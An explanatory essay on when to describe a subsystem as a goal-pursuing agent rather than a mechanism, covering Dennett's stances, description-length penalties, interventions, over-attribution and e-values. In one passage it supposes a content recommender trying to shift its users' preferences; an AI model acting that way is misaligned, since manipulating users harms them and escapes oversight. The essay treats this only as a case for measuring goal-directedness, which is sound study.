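# Identifying agents among subsystems: description-length penalties and tests of predictive gain under intervention

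## What does it mean to describe something as an agent?

An agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal. Economists, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers all use the word, and they mostly agree that a shopper comparing prices is an agent and a falling stone is not. They agree much less about thermostats, bacteria, companies and trained neural networks, partly because calling something an agent is a choice of description. We can predict what a system will do from its mechanism, or we can suppose that it has a goal and predict that it will do whatever serves that goal. Anyone can try the goal description on any object, so we need a rule for when it is useful. Researchers have developed two. Under the first, we accept a description only if its better predictions save more bits than it takes to write the description down. Under the second, we deliberately change something and check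 whether the goal description predicts the response better than a mechanical description does.

In a system of many interacting parts, the practical problem is deciding which ones to model as pursuing goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that economics textbooks specify which entities choose actions to maximise utility. Elsewhere, the modeller has to identify the agents. For example, a program that learns by trial and error may consist of one component that picks actions and another that adjusts the first. The whole program may pursue a goal competently even if neither component is an agent. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) raises the same difficulty for layered systems, where the components may have conflicting goals and it is unclear whether the agency belongs to them or to the whole. There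 are also many candidates to consider, since twenty parts can form more than a million possible groups.

Experts in different fields can disagree about whether the same system is an agent. A slime mould is a single cell with no nervous system, yet it finds the shortest path to food in a maze, and if someone cuts that path, it finds the next best. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how different fields would model it. A control theorist would write down coupled feedback loops and grant the mould minimal agency. A developmental biologist would see plain goal-directed behaviour, a cognitive scientist would likely refuse to call it an agent, and a computer scientist would see an optimisation process and no agent. Hallgren takes these models as different ways of compressing the same behaviour, each suited to what researchers in that field want to predict.

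### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The idea that prediction should decide whether to describe something as an agent comes from philosophy. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. Someone who knows the program can work out its reply to any move by following its instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance. Predictions made this way assume that every part does its job, so they require no knowledge of what the parts are made of, and they fail when the machine breaks down. Predictions from the physical stance are based on the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. Tracing a whole game this way would be possible in principle but hopelessly laborious, and in practice people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as in "It won't work with all that flood water in it".

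Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance or the physical stance. But a person could still work out which move would be most rational, given the goals and rules of chess and the information available to the machine, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The same person can move between all three stances, taking the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

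Dennett (1981) later set out the intentional stance as a procedure in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as the facts require. Dennett also gave a more everyday example of the design stance, an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do after someone pumps it full of liquid helium requires physics.

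This gives us a test for ascribing goals that doesn't require a theory of what goals really are. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the position as holding that we may ascribe mental states such as goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. For Dennett, it doesn't matter whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs, since the calculation comes out the same whatever we call the things ascribed. (Whether the success of such predictions is a fact about the system alone, or partly about the person predicting, is a separate dispute.) But "useful" is vague, since a goal description might help a little or a lot, and it might help only because nobody has tried an obvious alternative.

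### A stone, a thermostat and a Go player

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to make the idea precise. They drop the design stance and compare only two kinds of explanation, by goals and by mechanism. They introduce this comparison with three informal cases adapted from Dennett.

A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. If we instead describe the stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path and not another. We would have to say that it prefers parabolas, and specifying that preference puts Newton's laws back into the description, so the description is simpler without the desire.

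The thermostat is a borderline case. We can describe it by its mechanism, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". Neither description is noticeably longer than the other, which may be why people have disagreed for so long about whether a thermostat is an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) recount in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some authors count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that such things only behave in some ways as if they were. An example in the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests what the thermostat lacks. Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each set off by different sensory inputs. These behaviours are unlikely to share any physiological feature that other behaviours lack,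 so "it is looking for food" groups facts that no mechanical account would. A simple thermostat has one way of warming a room and one mechanism behind it, so there is little for a goal to group together.

For the third case, Orseau and colleagues replace the chess computer with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This neural network takes in a board position and outputs a move. Without the program's search through future positions, the network is purely reactive, like the thermostat, yet it still plays at a high level. A mechanical description would consist mostly of the network's weights, a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A description of its goal, winning at Go, takes one line. There can therefore be strong reason to describe a system by its goal even when it does no internal planning.

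In the Go case, "It wants to win" is a short description, but only someone who can work out which moves are good can use it to predict play. Dennett had conceded the same about chess, where an opponent who is worse than the computer at finding the best move will also be worse at predicting the computer. A measure of length alone leaves out how much work it takes to use a description.

### The terms, in a heated house

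Consider a house with a thermostat, a boiler, some rooms and some weather outside. A *subsystem* is any part of this that we choose to examine, with inputs from the rest and outputs to it. Here, the subsystem is the thermostat, which receives a temperature reading every five minutes and outputs "on" or "off". The *boundary* specifies which variables belong to the subsystem and which to its surroundings. We could instead draw it around the thermostat and the boiler together, which would give a subsystem whose output is heat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a thermostat's boundary can reasonably be drawn in several places.

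A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the outputs depend on the inputs. Here it might be "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off", perhaps with a sticky relay that gives the wrong output one time in twenty. In general, a policy can depend on the whole history of inputs and outputs, and it assigns a probability to each possible next output. McGregor and colleagues stress that a policy also covers inputs that never arrive, so someone who knows it knows how the system *would* behave under any sequence of inputs, whereas a logbook records only what the system did under one.

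A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of the outcomes that the subsystem is supposed to be pursuing. For the thermostat, each five-minute step scores 1 if the room ends it within half a degree of 20, and 0 otherwise. Orseau and colleagues also use a number between 0 and 1 at every step. The value of an action is the utility expected from it now and later, with later steps counting for less.

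We can now write two kinds of model. A *device model* predicts outputs directly from inputs, with no goal. For the thermostat it is a table with two rows. An *agent model* predicts outputs from a goal, some beliefs and a degree of competence. Suppose the reading is 19.2. In the device model, the row for "below 20" gives "on". The agent model includes the belief that five minutes of heating would bring the room to 19.8, while leaving the boiler off would let it fall to 18.9. Only the first outcome scores 1, so the model predicts "on", with probability 0.95 if we set its competence at 95 per cent. McGregor and colleagues regard two such models as compatible explanations of the same behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat them as rival hypotheses and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a given system is an agent.

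### Scoring a prediction in bits

The usual score for comparing models is log₂(1/*p*) bits for an event to which the model gave probability *p*, and lower scores are better. An event given probability 1 adds 0 bits, one given probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one given probability 1/4 adds 2. Our 95 per cent model adds 0.07 bits to its score whenever it is right and 4.3 bits whenever it is wrong. If a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, its score becomes infinite, which is one reason why agent models leave room for mistakes.

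A day contains 288 five-minute steps, so encoding the thermostat's outputs for a day takes 288 bits if we guess at even odds. If the thermostat departs from our agent model's favoured output on 14 of those steps, encoding the outputs with that model takes about 81 bits. The difference, divided by 288, is 0.72 bits per step. This is the model's *predictive gain*, the number of bits it saves per observation compared with a stated rival. The gain depends on the rival, and the agent model gains nothing over a device model with the same error rate, because the two models assign the same probabilities.

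Bits here are literally binary digits. If four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, we can write them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends, and the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 equal log₂(1/*p*). *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states that every probability distribution has a matching code of this kind, with lengths log₂(1/*p*) rounded up to a whole number, and that every such code has a matching distribution. The rounding becomes negligible for a long record, so better predictions let us write the record in fewer digits.

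Assuming that a chess computer has the goal of winning can shorten a description of its moves, even if the goal doesn't single out one move. Dennett remarks that a typical position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Suppose there are 32 legal moves. A model that treats them all as equally likely needs 5 bits to encode each move. A model that spreads 95 per cent of its probability evenly over the six sensible moves needs about 2.7 bits when the computer plays one of them, and about 9 when it plays something else.

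*Description length* includes both the bits needed to state a model and the bits needed to state the data with the model's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization? (2026)* gives the standard way of adding them, in which a sender transmits the model first, then the data encoded with it, and chooses the model that makes the total smallest. A model that is a thousand bits longer than another is chosen over it only if it saves more than a thousand bits on the data. The Go network's weights would predict its moves perfectly, but the sender would first have to transmit the weights.

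Some papers use natural logarithms, which give values in nats instead of bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so when MacDermott and colleagues score an even guess between two options at −0.69, the loss is one bit.

### Watching and intervening

A description of a system can score well on a record of past behaviour without showing what would happen under an intervention. Suppose that each litre of oil burnt in a day keeps our house two degrees warmer than the air outside. The thermostat has the boiler burn 10 litres on a day at freezing point and 5 litres on a day at 10 degrees, so it is 20 degrees indoors on both. The winter's log shows oil consumption changing with the weather while the indoor temperature stays the same, and a reader could easily conclude from it that burning oil does not warm the house. But if we override the thermostat on a freezing day and fix the boiler at 5 litres, the house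 settles at 10 degrees instead of 20.

Reading the log is observation. Fixing the boiler is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to part of the system. Formally, one takes the rule that normally sets a variable, replaces it with a chosen value, and leaves every other rule alone. The probability of a given day in the log is a product:

P(weather) × P(oil | weather) × P(indoor temperature | weather, oil)

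Intervening on the oil deletes the middle factor. We can infer that the day was mild if we *see* that the house burnt 5 litres, but we learn nothing about the weather if we *set* the amount to 5 litres. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, recall that this difference first led researchers from purely probabilistic models to causal ones, since we cannot tell from probabilities alone that a disease causes its symptoms and not the other way round.

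Goals can be hard to find in records, because a system that succeeds in holding something steady also removes the evidence of its influence. Records can also fail to distinguish a goal from a habit. Over a week of identical days, a timer that runs the boiler at fixed hours would leave the same log as a thermostat that aims at 20 degrees. Opening a window at noon would distinguish them, because only the thermostat responds to the draught. The choice of intervention also matters. Opening a window would not distinguish "on below 20" from "keep the room near 20", because the boiler would come on in both cases. Distinguishing those would require changing what the boiler does to the room.

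## Why can almost anything be labelled an agent?

Anything can be labelled an agent if the only requirement is that the label yields a correct prediction. Dennett illustrated this in a lecture on the intentional stance, using the lectern in the room. The lectern could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to remain there. An agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett's answer was that we already knew what the lectern would do and had chosen the belief and desire to fit.

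*Over-attribution* means labelling a subsystem an agent when the label doesn't help predict its behaviour. It has three separate causes. For any fixed behaviour, we can construct a goal that the behaviour serves perfectly. Even a small system contains so many possible subsystems that some will fit a goal by chance. And people see goals in moving objects without trying to.

### A goal for a rock

We can play the lectern trick on anything with a deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance. Write π(*s*) for the output that the policy gives in situation *s*, and define the utility of giving output *a* in that situation as

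*u*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the policy's total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that gives a different output only at the fourth step loses 0.9³, or 0.729, and totals 9.271. So the original policy is the only optimal one for this goal.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the same construction with scores of 0 and −1, and extends it to policies that involve chance. Every output the policy sometimes gives then earns the full score of 0. Under the scores built for a fair coin, a coin with two heads is also optimal, so the goal no longer singles out the fair coin's behaviour.

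A rock on level ground can be described as maximising utility. Its inputs are pushes, and its possible outputs are staying put and rolling in some direction. It stays put unless someone pushes it hard, and then it rolls the way it was pushed. If we assign a utility of 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to anything else, the rock maximises utility perfectly, so by this standard it is a better agent than a chess champion, who sometimes blunders.

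McGregor and colleagues prove a version of this result in which we also choose the system's beliefs. They describe a system by a signal that marks success and an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. For any deterministic policy, there is an environment in which any departure from that policy immediately and permanently rules out success. We can therefore say that the rock believes it must behave exactly as it does or lose any chance of success. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that we can't identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. They doubt that such a belief would ever be a useful explanation of a real agent, but concede that their framework can't rank one attribution above another.

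The construction relies on letting the utility function depend on the system's own outputs and be as complicated as the policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that disallowing either one blocks the construction.

Suppose first that the utility may depend only on the state of the world. A faulty thermostat might turn the boiler on in odd-numbered hours and off in even ones. This schedule perfectly serves some goal if the position of the switch can have utility, but not if only the room's temperature can. In steady weather, the room passes through the same temperatures while warming with the boiler on as while cooling with it off, so no ranking of temperatures makes that schedule the only best one. A language model produces its text just as the thermostat sets its switch, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how far the model pursues goals about its own text would tell us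 little.

This restriction doesn't exclude the rock, because the rock's position is both its output and a state of the world. "Stay here" therefore counts as a goal about the world.

The alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions. Our artificial goal has to contain the whole policy, and moving the policy into a utility function doesn't make it shorter. If a policy responds to twenty yes-or-no inputs with a yes or a no, its table has 1,048,576 rows and takes about a million bits to write down, unless the table has some pattern. "It wants to win at Go" contains no table of moves. The penalty doesn't exclude the rock, because its goal is also short. But "it stays put unless pushed" is just as short, so the agent model has no advantage over the device model, which was Dennett's complaint about the lectern.

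Some objects fit every goal because nothing they do makes any difference. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone in a maze with cheese. The stone cannot move, so whatever it does is the best it can do to get the cheese. They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and so looks like a perfect collector of black holes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives zero when a system has no causal influence on the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this covers the mouse, because it depends on what "influence" means. But by the measure's definition the mouse does score zero, because a model of an agent for whom every move is equally good predicts no better than guessing.

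Ruling out absurd goals doesn't tell us which of the remaining ones is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a policy has no unique division into a goal and a method of planning. A player who wants to win at chess and always picks the best move behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. It also shows that a reasonable preference for simple divisions doesn't pick out the true one, and that watching the policy in more environments doesn't help.

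### A million candidates

In the rock example, we took for granted which part of the world to examine, but usually we have to choose that too. Twenty variables have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets. If each variable can be an input, an output or left out, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. One way to shorten the list is to keep only groups that a small set of border variables, known as a Markov blanket, separates statistically from everything else.

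Each candidate subset can also be paired with many possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what it means for a mouse to want cheese. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or claim it for later. It might want only the protein. Ten such yes-or-no distinctions give 1,024 versions of the goal. Pairing each version with each of a million subsets gives about a billion agent models.

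Suppose that there are no agents at all, and that each subset's output is a coin flip at every step. We watch for twenty steps. Any one agent model has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰ of predicting all twenty outputs correctly. But we are trying 2³⁰ models, so on average 1,024 of them will have a perfect record. (Many of the goals will make the same predictions, so the successes will come in clusters, but this doesn't change the average.)

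Near misses are even easier to find. With only one goal to try, about 211 of the million subsets will match its predictions on at least 18 of the 20 steps. If a subset matches on exactly 18 and the model's competence is set at 90 per cent, the model encodes the record in 9.4 bits instead of 20, a predictive gain of 0.53 bits per step over guessing. Our thermostat model gained 0.72, so this subset would look like a fairly good agent. On the next twenty flips, the same model would do worse than guessing by an average of 0.74 bits per step.

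When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves, so enlarging the class can raise the score but never lower it. Taking the highest score is reasonable if we know the policy exactly, but if we have only a short record of behaviour, some of the score will be due to chance.

A longer record helps because each extra step halves the expected number of perfect matches. After 30 steps we would expect about one among our billion models, and after 40 steps about a thousandth of one. A description-length penalty corrects for the number of candidates directly, by adding the bits needed to specify the one we picked to its total description length. But more data won't rule out the artificial goal we gave the rock, because we constructed that goal to fit anything the rock does.

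### Fighting triangles

People usually see goals straight away, without searching through a billion models, and they often see them in things that have none. The classic demonstration is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The figures were pieces of cardboard on a glass plate, which they moved a short distance between exposures.

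Three groups of undergraduate women watched the film twice. Heider and Simmel asked the first group, of 34, to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story. All 33 reported that the two triangles fight, that the large one later tries to get out of the "house", and that the figures move the door rather than being moved by it.

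The 36 viewers in the second group were told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, so their answers show how far viewers agree once they are looking for agents, but not how readily people see them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and half explained the fight as two men competing for a woman, the disc.

The 44 viewers in the third group saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. In another, the triangle was Man struggling with Fate. Viewers saw agents almost as readily even when they disagreed about what the agents were doing, which is a reason not to treat the impression of agency as evidence for a particular goal.

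Later studies have had similar results. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, describes 13- to 23-second animations by Ratajska and colleagues that convey a range of social plots, using other shapes besides triangles and circles. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, people who watched a simple animation in a virtual-reality headset seemed to form stronger emotional connections with the shapes than people who watched on a screen. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that people tend to see interactions as social even in unlikely contexts, but don't always agree about which interactions are social.

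The 33 viewers may not have been mistaken, though. Heider and Simmel wrote "T and t fight, T wins" in their own summary of the film, explaining that a purely geometrical account would be too complicated and too hard to understand. The description in terms of goals was shorter. Someone had also arranged the triangles' movements for a purpose, although the cardboard triangles had no purpose of their own. But the viewers couldn't intervene, for example by blocking the large triangle's path to see whether it would go round.

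### Whose preferences count?

Calling something an agent when it isn't one is sometimes harmless. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but that you can trick it into taking the second-best. He had used this idea to work out how to protect an underground water pump, and people can use it without believing that lightning has desires.

The label matters much more if having a goal gives something a moral claim on us. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Formal versions normally start from a list of individuals and their utility functions. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, asks where that list would come from in a purely physical world.

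His model world is a cellular automaton. In the usual kind, each cell of a grid is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from the present ones. Nothing in the rule mentions agents. Oesterheld calls the pattern on any finite set of cells a structure, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out what it wants:

P(*u* | structure) = P(structure | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(structure)

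The first term on the right is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would have picked this structure. The second is the prior plausibility of *u*, which is lower for utility functions that take longer to describe. The chooser is hypothetical, but Oesterheld treats "this structure has the goal *u*" and "something that chose this structure had the goal *u*" as the same hypothesis, because only the second describes a process that could have produced the data.

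Suppose a patch of cells could hold any of 1,000 patterns, and we are comparing a goal *u*, with a prior of 0.001, to a constant utility function, which ranks all outcomes equally and has a prior of 0.5. A chooser with no preference picks each pattern with probability 0.001. If the pattern we find is the only one that serves *u* well, a chooser who wanted *u* would almost certainly have picked it, and the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of *u*. If 500 patterns would have served *u* equally well, the odds are 250 to 1 against *u*. This is why Oesterheld doesn't credit things with a desire to increase entropy, because entropy nearly always increases with or without them.

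No threshold determines which structures count. A structure's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities given the structure, and the moral aim is to maximise total welfare over all structures at all times. For a meaningless structure, most of the probability should go to constant utility functions, which have the same value whatever happens and so make no difference to any decision. A structure's influence on the total therefore depends on how much probability is left for utility functions that favour some outcomes over others.

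Oesterheld warns that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" might dominate the comparison. Suppose that each cell in a 20 by 20 patch can be full or empty, and that all of them are empty. A chooser with no preference, picking at random, would produce this pattern with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, whereas one who wanted the patch empty would produce it for certain. That goal takes very few bits to state, so the penalty on complicated goals barely reduces its probability. On these assumptions, Bayes' theorem makes it nearly certain that the empty patch prefers to be empty. We could avoid this result by assuming that an indifferent chooser favours simple patterns, but Oesterheld leaves these probabilities to be specified and regards them as ultimately subjective.

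The problem is worse because the sum runs over every finite set of cells, and our patch alone contains 2⁴⁰⁰ such sets, or about 10¹²⁰. If each had even a tiny preference for staying empty, building anything there would frustrate preferences that together outweigh those of everyone who has ever lived. We can't simply check whether this happens, because Oesterheld's formula can't be computed, even for a simulated world. Not everyone would regard this result as a mistake, and Oesterheld cites recent work by Brian Tomasik which suggests that ethically relevant preferences may be as universal as goal-directed behaviour. But if the weight of empty space depends on an arbitrary choice of prior, the moral conclusion depends on that choice too.

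### The cost of missing an agent

The opposite mistake, treating an agent as a mere mechanism, is just as serious in this scheme. If we wrongly assign a creature a constant utility function, its preferences don't count at all, because nothing that happens to it changes the total. Oesterheld is wary of admitting only things that are conscious, alive or persons, because nobody knows how to define these as yes-or-no properties of arbitrary physical systems. A rule that excludes empty space could also easily exclude an animal that we don't understand.

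Missing an agent also makes prediction harder. Dennett imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. A Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

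Dennett thinks that the Martian, besides doing extra work, misses a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martian can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But countless other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martian doesn't know this, it has missed the pattern, however accurate its predictions.

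In practice, people are more likely to miss an agent because they measured the wrong thing than because they know too much physics. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences. It could get a misleadingly low score if investigators record clicks and viewing times but not preferences. An analyst can also overlook an agent by drawing a learning program's causal diagram too coarsely, as can happen with an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them. Sometimes the calculation is too hard. Rajcic and Søgaard consider two mice in a maze, each of which has to guess what the other will do. Finding the best policy for either mouse soon becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. They argue that failing to measure a goal is no evidence that the goal is absent.

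The restrictions that exclude the rock can exclude real agents too. If a utility function can't depend on a system's own outputs, we exclude the dancer who cares about the movement itself. If we treat complicated goals as implausible from the start, we will be slow to recognise creatures that have them, and human goals can be very complicated. Dennett's example is a diner who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He doubts that anyone could attribute such a specific desire to a creature that couldn't express it in words.

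## How does a description-length penalty decide between agent and mechanism?

A description-length penalty favors the model that gives the shorter total message. This message consists of the model followed by the data encoded with its help, and statisticians call it a *two-part code*. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) trace this code to a 1978 proposal by Jorma Rissanen.

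If *L*(*H*) is the length of description *H*, and *P*(*D* | *H*) is the probability that it gives to the data *D*, the total is

*L*(*H*) + log₂(1/*P*(*D* | *H*)).

Bayes' rule ranks the descriptions in the same order if we give each one a prior probability of 2^(−*L*(*H*)). A description's probability given the data is then proportional to 2^(−*L*(*H*)) × *P*(*D* | *H*), which halves with every extra bit in the total. A description with a total 10 bits smaller than another's is therefore 1,024 times as probable. Prior probabilities can also be converted into lengths, so giving "agent" and "device" equal prior probabilities is equivalent to adding one bit to the length of each.

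Prior probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and *Kraft's inequality* guarantees that these don't. Half of all long binary strings begin with 0, a quarter begin with 10, and in general a codeword of *L* bits begins a fraction 2^(−*L*) of them. Since no codeword is the beginning of another, no string begins with two codewords, so the fractions add up to at most 1. This limits how many goals can have short codewords. If we give one goal a 1-bit codeword, all the other goals have to share the remaining half of the strings.

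We have to fix the code before we look at the behaviour. Otherwise we could assign the codeword "1" to whatever record we saw, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out. We don't have to believe any of the descriptions is literally true, which the tutorial counts as an advantage over the usual Bayesian reading, in which a prior is the probability that a hypothesis is true.

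### The price of an agent model

The description length of an agent model may have to include the bits that specify the boundary, the goal, the beliefs, the error rate, and the planning procedure, which turns the goal and beliefs into a favoured output.

We can count the bits each of these parts takes for the thermostat. Suppose that the house has 20 variables, so 5 bits are enough to name any of them, and that we have agreed to consider only subsystems with one input and one output. Temperatures run from 0 to 31.5 degrees in half-degree steps, which makes 64 values, or 6 bits. The beliefs are two rates, how fast the room warms with the boiler on and how fast it cools with the boiler off, at 5 bits each.

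| Part | Agent model (bits) | Device model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: one input, one output | 10 | 10 |
| Goal: which variable, which target | 11 | – |
| Beliefs: two rates | 10 | – |
| Planning procedure | 1 | – |
| Rule: threshold, and which side means "on" | – | 7 |
| Error rate | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 21 |

The error rate takes 4 bits because 288 observations are too few to estimate it more precisely. Grünwald and Roos give the general rule that each adjustable number in a well-behaved model takes about ½ log₂ *n* bits for *n* observations, plus a constant. The planning procedure takes only 1 bit because we assumed that whoever reads the message already has two planning programs and needs to know only which one to run. Writing out such a program could take hundreds of bits.

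Both models encode the day's record in 81 bits. Adding the length of each model gives totals of 117 bits for the agent model and 102 for the device model, compared with 288 for guessing. The device model is 15 bits shorter in total, which corresponds to odds of about 33,000 to 1 in its favor. But 10 of those 15 bits come from describing the agent's beliefs about how the house warms and cools. If we have already written down that description for some other purpose, we don't need to count it again. The difference then falls to 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1, which is closer to the usual view of a thermostat as a borderline case.

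An agent model can be shorter than a device model when one goal replaces many rules. Imagine a system that moves through a maze of 100 cells and heads for a different cell each day. A device model needs a table of the right move from every cell, at 2 bits per cell, so each destination adds 200 bits. An agent model needs a map and a planner, which might take 600 bits together, but each destination then adds only 7 bits. With three destinations, the device model takes 600 bits and the agent model 621. With four, they take 800 and 628. The map and planner make up most of the agent model's length and are encoded only once, so the agent model is shorter only if the system's behaviour is varied enough.

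The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* similarly compares the length of a program for an agent's behaviour with that of a utility function that the behaviour optimises. By the construction we used for the rock, the utility function never needs to be more than a constant amount longer than the program, but it can be much shorter.

### Charging for the search

The penalty also corrects for trying many candidates. In the simplest case, we fix a single code before recording *n* fair coin flips. All 2^*n* possible records are equally likely, but by Kraft's inequality at most 2^(*n*−*k*) of them can have codewords at least *k* bits shorter than the record itself. So the chance of saving *k* or more bits is at most 2^(−*k*), which is less than one in a million for 20 bits.

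The same limit applies when the true device model makes some records more likely than others. Let *P* be the probabilities from the device model and *Q* those from an agent model. The agent model saves log₂(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)) bits on a record *x*. If the device model is true, record *x* turns up with probability *P*(*x*), so the average value of the ratio *Q*/*P* is

Σ *P*(*x*) × *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) ≤ 1.

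If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, it reaches 1,024 with probability at most 1/1,024, because a higher probability would push the average above 1 (*Markov's inequality*). In general, the ratio reaches 2^*k* with probability at most 2^(−*k*), so a false agent model beats the true device model by *k* or more bits with at most that probability.

Now suppose that we have many candidates, each with its own boundary and goal, and count the length of each one's description against it. A candidate with a description of *L* bits has to save *L* + *k* bits on the data to win by *k* bits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 2^(−*L*−*k*), or 2^(−*k*) × 2^(−*L*). The chance that at least one candidate wins by *k* bits is at most the sum of these bounds. By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^(−*L*) add up to at most 1 over all the candidates, so the chance of a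 false win by *k* bits is at most 2^(−*k*), however many candidates we search. The candidates don't have to be independent, which matters because subsystems of the same system overlap.

When all the candidates predict the same outputs, we can treat the whole search as one model. Grünwald and Roos show that if we take the best candidate's score for each possible record, after deducting its description-length penalty, the scores add up to at most 1. A search that fits some records very well must therefore fit others badly.

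With this penalty, we reject the billion agent models that we tried on coin flips. Predicting 20 flips perfectly saves only 20 bits, and naming one of 2³⁰ models takes 30, so even a model with a perfect record gives a description 10 bits longer than guessing does. After 40 flips, a perfect record would make the description 10 bits shorter than guessing, but the chance that any of the models has one is at most 1 in 1,024.

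*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes the ratio *Q*/*P* as the payoff of a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract that returns *Q*/*P* dollars once the data are in. If *P* is correct, the sceptic can't expect to make money, so a large return is evidence against *P*. An *e-value* is any score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true.

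This kind of evidence remains valid no matter when we stop observing, which is useful when someone might keep watching a subsystem until it looks purposeful. Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin flips with seven heads. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.035 if the plan was to flip eight times, but 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. The likelihood ratio is a valid score under both plans.

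The description-length penalty doesn't protect us if we discard inconvenient data. Someone who reports only the most purposeful-looking stretch of a thermostat's 288-step day has searched through 41,616 possible stretches. As with any other search, we correct for this by adding the bits needed to name the choice, here 15.3, to the description.

### The device model has to be the true one

All of these limits depend on the device model correctly describing how the outputs are produced. The thermostat's agent model saved 207 bits compared with guessing, far more than the 36 bits needed to describe the model. This shows that the thermostat's outputs aren't random, but not that the thermostat has a goal, because the two-row table also saves 207 bits.

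We could compare the agent model with an average over a whole class of device models, but the guarantee can then fail even if the true device is in the class. Suppose a relay has stuck and the boiler is always on. Our class contains every device that turns the boiler on with some fixed probability, and we weight all those probabilities equally. This average gives 1,000 "on" outputs in a row a probability of 1/1,001. An agent model under which the relay "wants the boiler on" and never makes a mistake gives them a probability of 1. The agent model therefore encodes the outputs in almost 10 fewer bits, or about 9 fewer if we add a bit for choosing "on" over "off". An advantage this large would be very rare if the guarantee held, but it is certain when the relay is stuck.

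The agent model did better here because we supplied its rule in advance, while the device average had to learn the same rule from the data. Ramdas and Wang note that a ratio of two averages, the usual Bayesian comparison, isn't always an e-value. It always is one if we replace the average over devices with the device that fits the data best in hindsight. For the stuck relay, that device gives the record a probability of 1, so the agent model can't shorten the description.

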